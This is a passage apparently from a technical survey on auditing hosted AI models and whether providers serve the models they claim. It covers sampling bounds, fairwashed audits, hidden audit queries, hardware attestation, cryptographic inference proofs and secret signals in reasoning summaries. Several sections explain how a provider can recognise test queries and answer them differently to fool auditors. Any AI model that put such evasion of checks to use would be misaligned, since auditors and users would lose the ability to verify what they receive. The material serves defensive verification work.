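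A tester who sent one new prompt every hour during those 15 days would have run about 360 tests without triggering the fault. To find it, they would have had to give Claude Code a task, wait more than an hour, and then continue for several turns. Testing the model through the API would also have missed the fault, which was in the software around the model. Willison (2026) notes that users had complained about Claude Code's quality for two months, and that their complaints had real causes.

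Testers can cover some of these cases by replaying real conversations, including the pauses. The sampling bound then applies to whole conversations, so testers need to replay 300 of them to establish a limit of 1%. This takes much longer and costs much more than sending 300 short prompts.

### What repeated testing adds

Repeating the same queries extends a test over time but doesn't cover more inputs. An owner who sends the same 300 pictures every day still has a limit of 1% after 100 days. With 300 new pictures a day, the total reaches 30,000 and the limit falls to 0.01%, provided the model stayed the same throughout. If someone altered it after day 90, only the last 3,000 pictures count, and the limit for the altered model is 0.1%. To use new pictures, the owner needs a trusted copy of the model or a large stock of reference answers recorded in advance.

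Repeated tests can also catch a gradual change if the tester always compares with the first recording. The log-probability study compared each day with the day before, so a shift of 0.9 per day would never have reached its threshold of 1.0, even though it would total 9 after ten days. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by comparing every new set of replies, typically collected every few hours, with the original baseline. Their system also records when each stable period began and ended, which helps users identify earlier results from the same version.

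Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, so eight of them came after an earlier change on the same endpoint. Comparing each endpoint only at the start and end of the study would have revealed at most one change per endpoint, and none where a later change had restored the original model.

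## What can be guaranteed when the provider may treat tests differently?

A provider that recognizes test queries can answer them with the original model and use the altered one for everyone else. If the tester has no other source of answers, no number of these queries will reveal the alteration. To guarantee anything about the answers users get, the tester needs either queries that the provider can't distinguish from real requests or a second source of answers.

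Much of the research on this problem concerns fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a model treats two groups of people equally. A provider with an unfair model may want to show the regulator a fairer one, just as a provider that has tampered with a model may want to show the tester the original.

### Why a single interface is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, consider a provider that offers auditors a special API and therefore knows which queries are tests. The basic negative result follows in four steps:

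1. The provider has two models, the original and an altered one.
2. It answers every test query with the original and every other query with the altered model.
3. The tester gets exactly the answers that an honest provider would give.
4. Any rule for raising an alarm depends only on those answers, so it flags the dishonest provider exactly as often as an honest one.

The test's power therefore equals its false-alarm rate. A rule that flags 5% of honest providers also flags 5% of dishonest ones, however many queries the tester sends. A passed test shows only what the interface returned to the tester, which may differ from what users receive.

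A revised version of the paper simulates this with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive answer only 0.24 times as often as men, while the fairness rule required a ratio of at least 0.8. For example, 50% of men and 12% of women might get a positive answer. Changing 32% of the women's negative answers to positive would then raise their share to 40% and the ratio to 0.8. In the simulation, 32% was also the point at which the auditor wrongly concluded that the model was fair. The provider changes only the answers it gives the auditor, so users see no improvement.

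In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a provider can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. They also cite the case of Meta, which, according to a 2025 Reuters report, tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements, so the regulators' results gave a false picture of how well it was controlling scams.

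*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers a company that resells access to language models, inspects incoming prompts, and sends suspected tests to the advertised model. If the reseller answers 30% of ordinary requests with a different model but only 1% of the tester's, even a perfect statistical test of the tester's replies will find a substitution rate of 1%.

### When the provider has to stand by its answers

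The tester is in a better position if the answers to test queries come from the deployed model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume this, but allow the provider to switch models after the audit. They also assume that the provider is *self-consistent*, meaning it never changes an answer it has already given. If it did, the tester could find out by repeating the query. The provider can still change its answers to all other queries.

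The tester then wants to know how much the audited property could still change. Let μ(h) be that property for a model h. In the paper, it is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive answer. An audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if

|μ(h₁) − μ(h₂)| < ε

for any two models h₁ and h₂ that the provider could use and that agree with every answer it gave in the audit.

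Whether a few queries can achieve this depends on what kinds of model the provider could use. Suppose the tester knows that a spam filter adds up links and exclamation marks using weights that can't be negative. If it labels a message with three links as "spam", it must do the same for every message with more links and at least as many exclamation marks. So one well-chosen query can determine the answers to many others. But if a model can assign any combination of labels, the tester can't infer anything about its other answers from one query.

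For such a model, Godinot and colleagues prove that no method of choosing queries beats random sampling. All that matters is how much of each group the auditor tests:

largest possible change in μ = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

After an audit of 10% of each group, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive answers could still change by as much as 1.8. Without an audit it could change by 2, from everyone in group A and no one in group B getting a positive answer to the reverse. The researchers extend the result to models that can fit any labels on the tested inputs and still follow a chosen pattern almost everywhere else. They conclude that large models now in use can't be audited more efficiently than by random sampling.

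One measure of a model type's flexibility, or *capacity*, is how well it can fit random labels. A capacity of 1 means it can fit any labels perfectly, and a capacity near 0 means it does little better than chance. In experiments with four types of model on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, models with higher capacity were harder to audit.

On the two larger datasets, the most accurate models had fairly low capacity, so an honest provider's model would probably be easy to audit. But a dishonest provider could choose a model that is much harder to audit, usually losing less than 1% in accuracy. The experiments used small models for tabular data, not large neural networks.

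The same problem affects tests for tampering. A self-consistent provider could alter a model after the first test but preserve the model's answers to the queries used in that test, so repeating those queries would never reveal the change. The tester needs new queries each time, and the provider must not be able to tell that they are tests.

### Why sensitive markers are recognizable

Random testing takes many queries, so owners often use markers instead, which are inputs chosen because tampering is likely to change their outputs. Hoque and colleagues prove that the more often markers' outputs change compared with those of ordinary inputs, the easier it must be to tell the two kinds of input apart.

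Let Δ be the flip rate of markers minus that of ordinary inputs, averaged over some set of possible alterations. Consider a recognizer that labels each input as a marker or an ordinary input. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the share of markers it gets right and the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. Random guessing gives 50%. For the best possible recognizer,

balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|) / 2

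If markers and ordinary inputs came from the same distribution, they would flip equally often on average. A gap between their flip rates therefore means the distributions differ by at least as much as the gap.

For example, SDBF's markers flipped 49.4% of the time and ordinary inputs 7.1%, so Δ is 0.423. To simplify, suppose that some inputs are fragile and flip under every alteration, while the rest never flip. Then 49.4% of markers and 7.1% of ordinary inputs are fragile. A recognizer that labels all fragile inputs as markers and the rest as ordinary is right about 49.4% of markers and 92.9% of ordinary inputs. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 71%, which matches the formula:

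(1 + 0.423) / 2 = 0.71

Nearly all real requests are ordinary, so even a small error rate on them can produce more false matches than there are markers. Fewer than 71% of the requests it labels as markers may therefore be markers.

The theorem gives only a minimum balanced accuracy. The gap for sensitive samples was 0.059, which guarantees 53%, but accuracy can be higher because markers can also differ from ordinary inputs in ways unrelated to their flip rate. In the experiments, markers from all five methods lost their advantage over ordinary inputs when the provider knew the method, although an advantage remained in a few settings where the provider did not know it.

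The theorem also limits how sensitive a well-hidden marker can be. If no recognizer can identify the markers with a balanced accuracy above 55%, the gap is at most 0.10. So if ordinary inputs flip 7.1% of the time, the markers can flip at most 17.1% of the time. By the usual formula, 99% detection then takes at least 25 queries, compared with 7 for SDBF's markers when the provider treats them like any other input.

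Hoque and colleagues tried to design markers that were harder to recognize. These markers flipped 7.2% of the time, barely more often than ordinary inputs, and the method produced no modified picture in about a quarter of cases.

### Hiding tests among real requests

Ordinary inputs avoid this problem because they are no more sensitive than the requests they resemble. If the provider can't tell tests from real requests, the sampling bound still holds, so 300 unchanged labels show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of labels differ. To hide the altered model, the provider would have to answer tests with the original model, but it couldn't do that without also using the original model for a similar share of real requests.

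For this to work, the tester has to draw the inputs from the same distribution as real requests and send them through the same accounts. The timing and number of queries must also look normal. A random sample of customers' photographs would still stand out if it arrived every day at noon from an account that sent nothing else.

The tester also needs more queries. If 7.1% of ordinary inputs change label, a 99% chance of detection, meaning at least one changed label, takes 63 queries. A tester who wants more evidence needs 221 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels.

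If the provider recognizes some of the tests, the bound weakens. Suppose it recognizes 90% of them, regardless of whether the altered model would change their labels. Only the other 10% can reveal tampering, so the tester needs about 3,000 queries instead of 300 to establish the 1% limit. In practice, the tester won't know what share the provider recognizes, so it can't correct for this.

A customer with a trusted copy of the model can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the test inputs after the provider has answered. Suppose a company sends 100,000 photographs a month to a deterministic classifier and keeps the labels. At the end of the month, it picks 3,000 photographs at random and runs them through its copy. If all 3,000 labels match, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 100 of the month's labels (0.1%) differ from the copy's.

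The provider can't treat these tests differently because they were chosen after it returned the labels. It could still treat other customers differently, so the result applies only to this company's requests.

### Comparing two sources of answers

A regulator may have to use an official audit API that identifies its queries as tests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking some of the answers against what ordinary users see. This can be laborious because websites often limit the number of queries and block automated visitors, and they may not display all the information the regulator needs.

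The comparison is easiest when both sources should return the same data. Any discrepancy then suggests that the provider treats auditors and users differently, unless something innocent, such as a delayed update, caused the discrepancy. Researchers found such discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections.

If the sources return different kinds of data, the auditor needs a *proxy*, a rule for predicting what one source should return from the other's data. Suppose an audit API reports how much a video platform pays each creator, and the website shows the views and the payment per view for each video. The auditor can multiply the two for each video, add up the results for each creator and compare the total with the API's figure.

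If a proxy lets the auditor verify every answer from the API, the auditor could conduct the whole audit using the public data, and the API only saves work. The same applies to an owner with a trusted copy, who can compare the copy's labels directly with those that an ordinary user account receives. An auditor who needs the API therefore cannot verify some of its answers.

Imperfect proxies can still reveal manipulation. Let a be the proxy's accuracy and γ the share of answers that the provider changes. The revised paper gives the expected share of mismatches as

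γ × a + (1 − γ) × (1 − a)

The first term counts changed answers where the proxy is right, and the second counts unchanged answers where the proxy is wrong. In the income experiment, the proxy predicted gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. The mismatch rate would therefore be 5.8% for an honest provider and 34% for one that changed 32% of its answers.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that checking 127 of 750 queries against the second source detected this manipulation with 70% power, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Checking about 340 gave 100% power but measured fairness less precisely, because fewer queries were left for that. The 70% figure is surprisingly low, since by the formula above, 127 queries should produce about 43 mismatches instead of 7, which would make detection almost certain. The number of checks a real audit needs is therefore unclear, especially since the researchers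 simulated both sources.

The method also requires that the provider not recognize the auditor on the user interface, or it could manipulate both sources. The provider must have no influence over the auditor's estimate of the proxy's accuracy either. If it could convince the auditor that a mismatch rate of 34% is normal, the test's power would fall to the false-alarm rate, however many queries the auditor checked.

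### Using private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor without a second source may still know many of the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a labeled dataset and becomes suspicious if the model makes too many mistakes on it. A provider that changes answers to appear fair will often make some of them wrong.

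The dataset has to be private. If the provider knows what the auditor expects, it can choose answers that look accurate and pass the fairness test. The paper proves that the provider can always do this if at least one such set of answers exists.

With a private dataset, the chance of detection depends on the number of queries and the ratio of two distances. The first is the distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest set of answers that is perfectly fair. The second is the largest distance from those labels that the auditor accepts as honest error. If the ratio is zero, the auditor's own labels are already fair, and the test can't detect manipulation. If the ratio is 1, detection is certain. With 100 queries, the chance is about 20% at a ratio of 0.1 and 98% at 0.3. (The printed formula can give probabilities above 100%. These figures correct what appears to be a sign error.)

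This calculation assumes that the true model is equally likely to lie anywhere within the accepted distance, which may not hold for real models. In experiments on photographs of celebrities and on US census data, providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set the limit on mistakes at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. The difference a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, predicting whether a celebrity was smiling. Models make few mistakes on that task, so the auditor could set a strict limit.

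If the auditor is certain of some answers, a single wrong one reveals the manipulation. Suppose a provider changes m of its answers to n audit queries, and the auditor has mixed in k check queries with known answers. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculate

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider can't recognize a check query. With 400 audit queries and 20 hidden checks, the auditor has an 88% chance of detecting 40 changed answers but only a 10% chance of detecting two. If the provider recognizes half the checks and leaves their answers alone, the first figure falls to 64%. If it recognizes all of them, detection is impossible.

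Private knowledge helps only if the provider has to give wrong answers to pass the test. A provider that has altered an owner's classifier but kept the original can use the original to answer every test query correctly, so m is zero and even a perfect set of private labels can't expose the change. To catch that provider, the owner has to check the answers that users receive.

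## What must the provider supply for a stronger guarantee?

If the provider might answer test queries differently from real requests, the tester needs more than answers from the provider. The table compares four kinds of cooperation.

| What the provider supplies | What it establishes | What the tester must trust | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a large set of queries, of which the auditor secretly reads some | The provider fixed its answers before it could know which ones counted | Cryptography and the auditor's own list of correct answers | Answering the whole set, plus milliseconds to seconds per answer read | Research code |
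| Attestation | Which software and model a machine loaded | The chip and its manufacturer | 1% to 3% of throughput on a well-configured server | On sale for some cloud servers, a prototype for microcontrollers |
| Cryptographic proof | The named model computed this exact answer | Cryptography | 41 to 50 times the original computation for each proved answer | Research code for open models of about 30 billion weights |
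| Secret signals in reasoning summaries | The summary fits the named model | The auditor and the software that holds the auditor's secrets | Training a small add-on for each model | Research code for models of up to 7 billion weights |

### Audits with hidden queries

Ordinary fairness audits are fragile because a few answers can decide the result. In the earlier example with two equal groups, changing two of 400 answers hid a gap of 0.01. In general, the provider has to change at least

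(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates and n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. If that group makes up only 40 of the 400 queries, one changed answer is enough.

The 2026 protocol from Godinot and colleagues makes the provider answer before it knows which answers count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
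2. The provider labels all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that ties it to that table of labels.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the set and reads only those labels, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the labels it has read.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table holds the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number separately, so the provider can't tell the 1 from the zeros. This kind of encryption still allows arithmetic, so the provider can multiply each encrypted number by the label in the same position and add up the results:

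1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1

The sum is also encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The provider treats every label the same way, so it learns nothing about the auditor's choice. Another proof shows that the answer came from the table used to compute the digest.

Reading one label took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no labels, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte table. These times exclude labeling the candidate set and preparing the table.

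The protocol's main theorem says that the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

labels. Here d is the gap on the whole candidate set and N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set. The square root is a safety margin, which the provider needs because it can't predict the auditor's sample. With 2,000 candidates and 400 labels read, both split equally between the groups, hiding a gap of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 220 changed labels by this formula, compared with two in the ordinary audit.

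The paper presents this number as a lower bound on the provider's effort, but the theorem proves only that this many changes are enough. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of failing could change about 10 labels. That is 0.5% of the candidate set, so hidden check queries with known answers would be no more likely to catch these changes than to catch two changed answers out of 400.

In experiments on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, the candidate sets held between 2,778 and 36,450 inputs, and the auditor read half of them. The provider tried to hide half of its gap. With 50 check queries, the chance of catching it rose from 68% to 90% in the best of seven settings. In the worst, where the smaller group made up 8% of the set, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. In all seven settings, the safety margin was larger than the gap the auditor tolerated, so the calculation assumes that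 the provider removes its whole gap instead of half. This roughly doubles the detection rates where they are low, but a provider that took more risk would be harder to catch.

Hiding the queries is less useful for detecting a changed model, since a provider that kept the original can still use it to label every candidate correctly. It helps more if the provider no longer has the original and has to buy correct answers elsewhere, because the provider then needs 2,000 answers instead of 400.

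The digest may be more useful because it gives the tester a fixed record to compare with the answers ordinary accounts receive. But the provider knows the candidate set and could answer those inputs from the table. To prevent this, the set would have to include much of what customers send, so that answering from the table would mean serving customers correctly.

### Attestation on servers

Cai and colleagues describe how to build an attested service for language models. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the provider's administrators can't read or alter it. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the core of the operating system and its startup files, and signs the result. The startup files include a program that checks the rest of the disk. The software that runs the model then checks the hash of the weights.

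A user verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values, which anyone can calculate if the software is open source. If the weights are public, the user can calculate their hash too. If the weights are secret, the hash shows only that the same name always refers to the same weights.

A genuine attestation report is worthless if the answers come from another machine. The program inside the protected machine therefore creates its own key pair and keeps the private key. The user checks that the public key belongs to the attested program and uses it to set up an encrypted connection. Only that program can then read the prompt and write the reply, so the provider can't send tests to one model and ordinary requests to another. The provider may still run other servers, and the guarantee covers only connections on which someone has checked the key.

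Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU) that supports this protection. The table shows the overhead that Cai and colleagues measured in 2025 for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100.

| Measure | One request at a time | 64 requests at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay before the first token | 9% | 16% |
| Loss of throughput | 15% | 3% |

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200, where the overhead is high for small batches and short prompts but falls as they grow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that throughput on the next-generation B200 fell by 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and by 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be useful.

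Only some cloud providers offer the necessary hardware. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered protected H100s for production use at the time. The H100 also leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, which the Blackwell generation corrects. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a protected cloud machine with one H100, so customers can already rent suitable hardware for models of that size. Providers that use other chips, such as Google's TPUs, might have to redesign their systems.

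Researchers have broken hardware protections of this kind before, including with the attacks on Intel's SGX and TDX that *PAL*M* (2026) cites.

### Attestation on small devices

Attestation shows what software a device has installed, but not what the device computes afterward. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, close this gap with a proof of execution, which covers a single result:

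1. The tester sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, and names the program to run.
2. The device runs the program while a small trusted component protects it, and stops if anything interferes.
3. The trusted component signs a statement that links the challenge, the program and the result.
4. The tester checks the signature and compares the statement with the expected values.

The challenge prevents the device from resending an old result. The proof also fails if the device used a different model or never finished the calculation. Because every result can come with its own proof, the tester doesn't need to disguise any queries.

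VECODI uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some Arm microcontrollers that divides the chip into a secure part and a normal part. The secure part usually has only tens of kilobytes of working memory, which is too little for most neural networks. VECODI therefore keeps the network in normal memory and has the secure part shield that memory from other software. The protected program also reads the camera or sensor directly, so malware can't feed it false input.

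On a development board, this protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the time needed to produce each result. It requires the tester to trust 96% less code than earlier designs that put the network's software in the secure part. The researchers have published the prototype, but a manufacturer would still have to install the keys and the trusted component before shipping a device.

Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including deliberately induced faults. An electromagnetic pulse like those in the earlier experiments could therefore corrupt the calculation while the program and model still match their expected values, and the device might then sign a wrong result.

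### Cryptographic proof of an answer

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that would be different for any other weights. It can then send each answer with a proof that the committed model produced exactly that text from the user's prompt. The tester can check the proof without running the model.

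These systems turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials and check them at random points. Two different straight lines, for example, meet at most once. If a provider claims two lines are the same and the tester compares them at a point chosen at random from two billion, a false claim has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Real proofs use more complicated polynomials and a larger range of points.

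Such a proof needs arithmetic that gives the same result every time, but rounding varies in ordinary language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof covers every token of the reply, including the random draws, whose seed depends on a number the user supplies. The table gives the time to prove one sequence on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000.

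| Model | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 seconds |

Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. The proofs are 106 to 477 megabytes, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core.

Converting a model to whole numbers changes its outputs. The original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. But the whole-number versions of both Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so the provider has to serve that version.

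Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, according to Solberg's comparison, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes. It has proved results from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion for each token. On one H100, it processes text in windows of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second. But by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

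Some published proving times are projected rather than measured. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2, a far smaller model, based on tests of smaller components on ordinary processors.

### Proving a random sample of requests

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer if it can't predict which ones an auditor will ask about. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. The provider returns each reply with a commitment to the scores behind it. The auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving the commitment, when it is too late for the provider to switch models.

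If the provider is dishonest on 10% of requests and each check is conclusive, 44 checks have a 99% chance of catching the provider. With Sable's proofs, 44 checks of 4,096-token requests would cost about $2.80 if the service runs Sable's whole-number version for everyone.

IMMACULATE instead lets the provider run the model in its usual form, so its checks can't require an exact match. For each audited reply, a trusted program recalculates the probabilities at full precision over the same tokens and measures how far the provider's probabilities are from its own. It flags the reply if the distance is large at too many tokens. For Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the provider ran the usual 16-bit version, 1.7% when it ran an 8-bit version, and 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

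Individual replies are harder to classify. The checks flagged 42% to 99% of replies from a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from an 8-bit version. If 10% of replies are dishonest, checking 108 replies gives at least a 99% chance of one or more flags for every substitute tested, but the hardest 8-bit case requires about 3,500 checks.

To avoid accusing honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 checks a day and raising an alarm only if four or more replies are flagged. If each check has a 0.1% chance of catching a provider that is dishonest on 10% of requests, a single day of checks raises an alarm about 35% of the time, and a month of daily audits is almost certain to raise at least one. They estimate that the chance of flagging an honest reply is below 1 in 100,000, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand replies, none of which was wrongly flagged.

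Recording the scores reduced an honest provider's throughput by no more than 1%. To check audited replies, the prototype recalculates them inside an Intel processor with protected memory instead of using a mathematical proof. This recalculation takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original GPU calculation. The auditor therefore still has to trust hardware, but the provider needs that hardware only for audits, not on every server.

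IMMACULATE can also detect when a provider charges for reasoning tokens it never generated. Comparing the visible replies can't reveal this, because the overcharging doesn't change their text.

### Secret signals in reasoning summaries

Some services hide a model's reasoning but show the user a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, hide a secret signal in that summary. In their system, SumMark, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary. No two models share more than 30% of their lists. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model to make its summaries use the listed tokens more often.

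To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens from the named model's list and calculates

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 60 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with only 40 has a Z of −4, which is strong evidence that another model wrote it.

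The researchers tested four models, each with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, in seven pairings of a named model and a substitute. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% for each summary.

| Type of task | Average detection | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| General questions | 97.5% | 87.4% |
| Programming | 100% | 100% |

SumMark also flagged 92% to 99.9% of summaries from 8-bit versions of three of the models, but only 4% to 45% for the smallest model. 8-bit versions are hard to detect with most tests of ordinary replies. The add-on barely changed the accuracy of the models' answers, because it is active only while the model writes the summary.

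SumMark's main weakness is that a provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the named model write the summary, and the summary would pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish where the answer came from unless something else ties the answer to the summary.

The signal is also vulnerable to rewriting and imitation. When the researchers rewrote the summaries using two languages, average detection on mathematics fell to 79%. They also trained substitutes to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case the test accepted 63% of the imitations. The design also requires that the provider be able to use the add-ons but not copy them, which means running them in a protected program or through a service that the auditor runs.

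The auditor can check any customer's summary after the provider has sent it, so the provider has no test queries to recognize. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single failed summary is weak evidence, so the auditor needs to look at how many fail.

### Which methods suit devices and APIs

Proof of execution is the best fit for an embedded device with the necessary hardware, because it adds little delay and covers each result. Many devices lack that hardware, so their owners still depend on markers and reference answers. Even a device that uses proof of execution should regularly classify a few reference pictures, since these can reveal physical faults that the signature misses. Cryptographic proofs are far too demanding for a microcontroller. Sable, for example, needs up to 188 gigabytes of memory in addition to the GPU's own. Carrying a signal in a summary isn't an option either for a classifier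 that returns only a label.

For an API, attestation is the most practical choice in 2026 if the provider already uses suitable chips. It works for secret weights and adds little overhead on a busy server. If the weights are public and the tester doesn't want to rely on a chip maker, proofs of a random sample are feasible, but the provider has to serve a whole-number version of the model. Hidden audit sets suit a regulator that can require a provider to label thousands of cases and wants to measure a property such as fairness. SumMark might suit a provider that will let an auditor prepare its models but won't change its servers' hardware, as long as customers understand that the guarantee covers only the summary.
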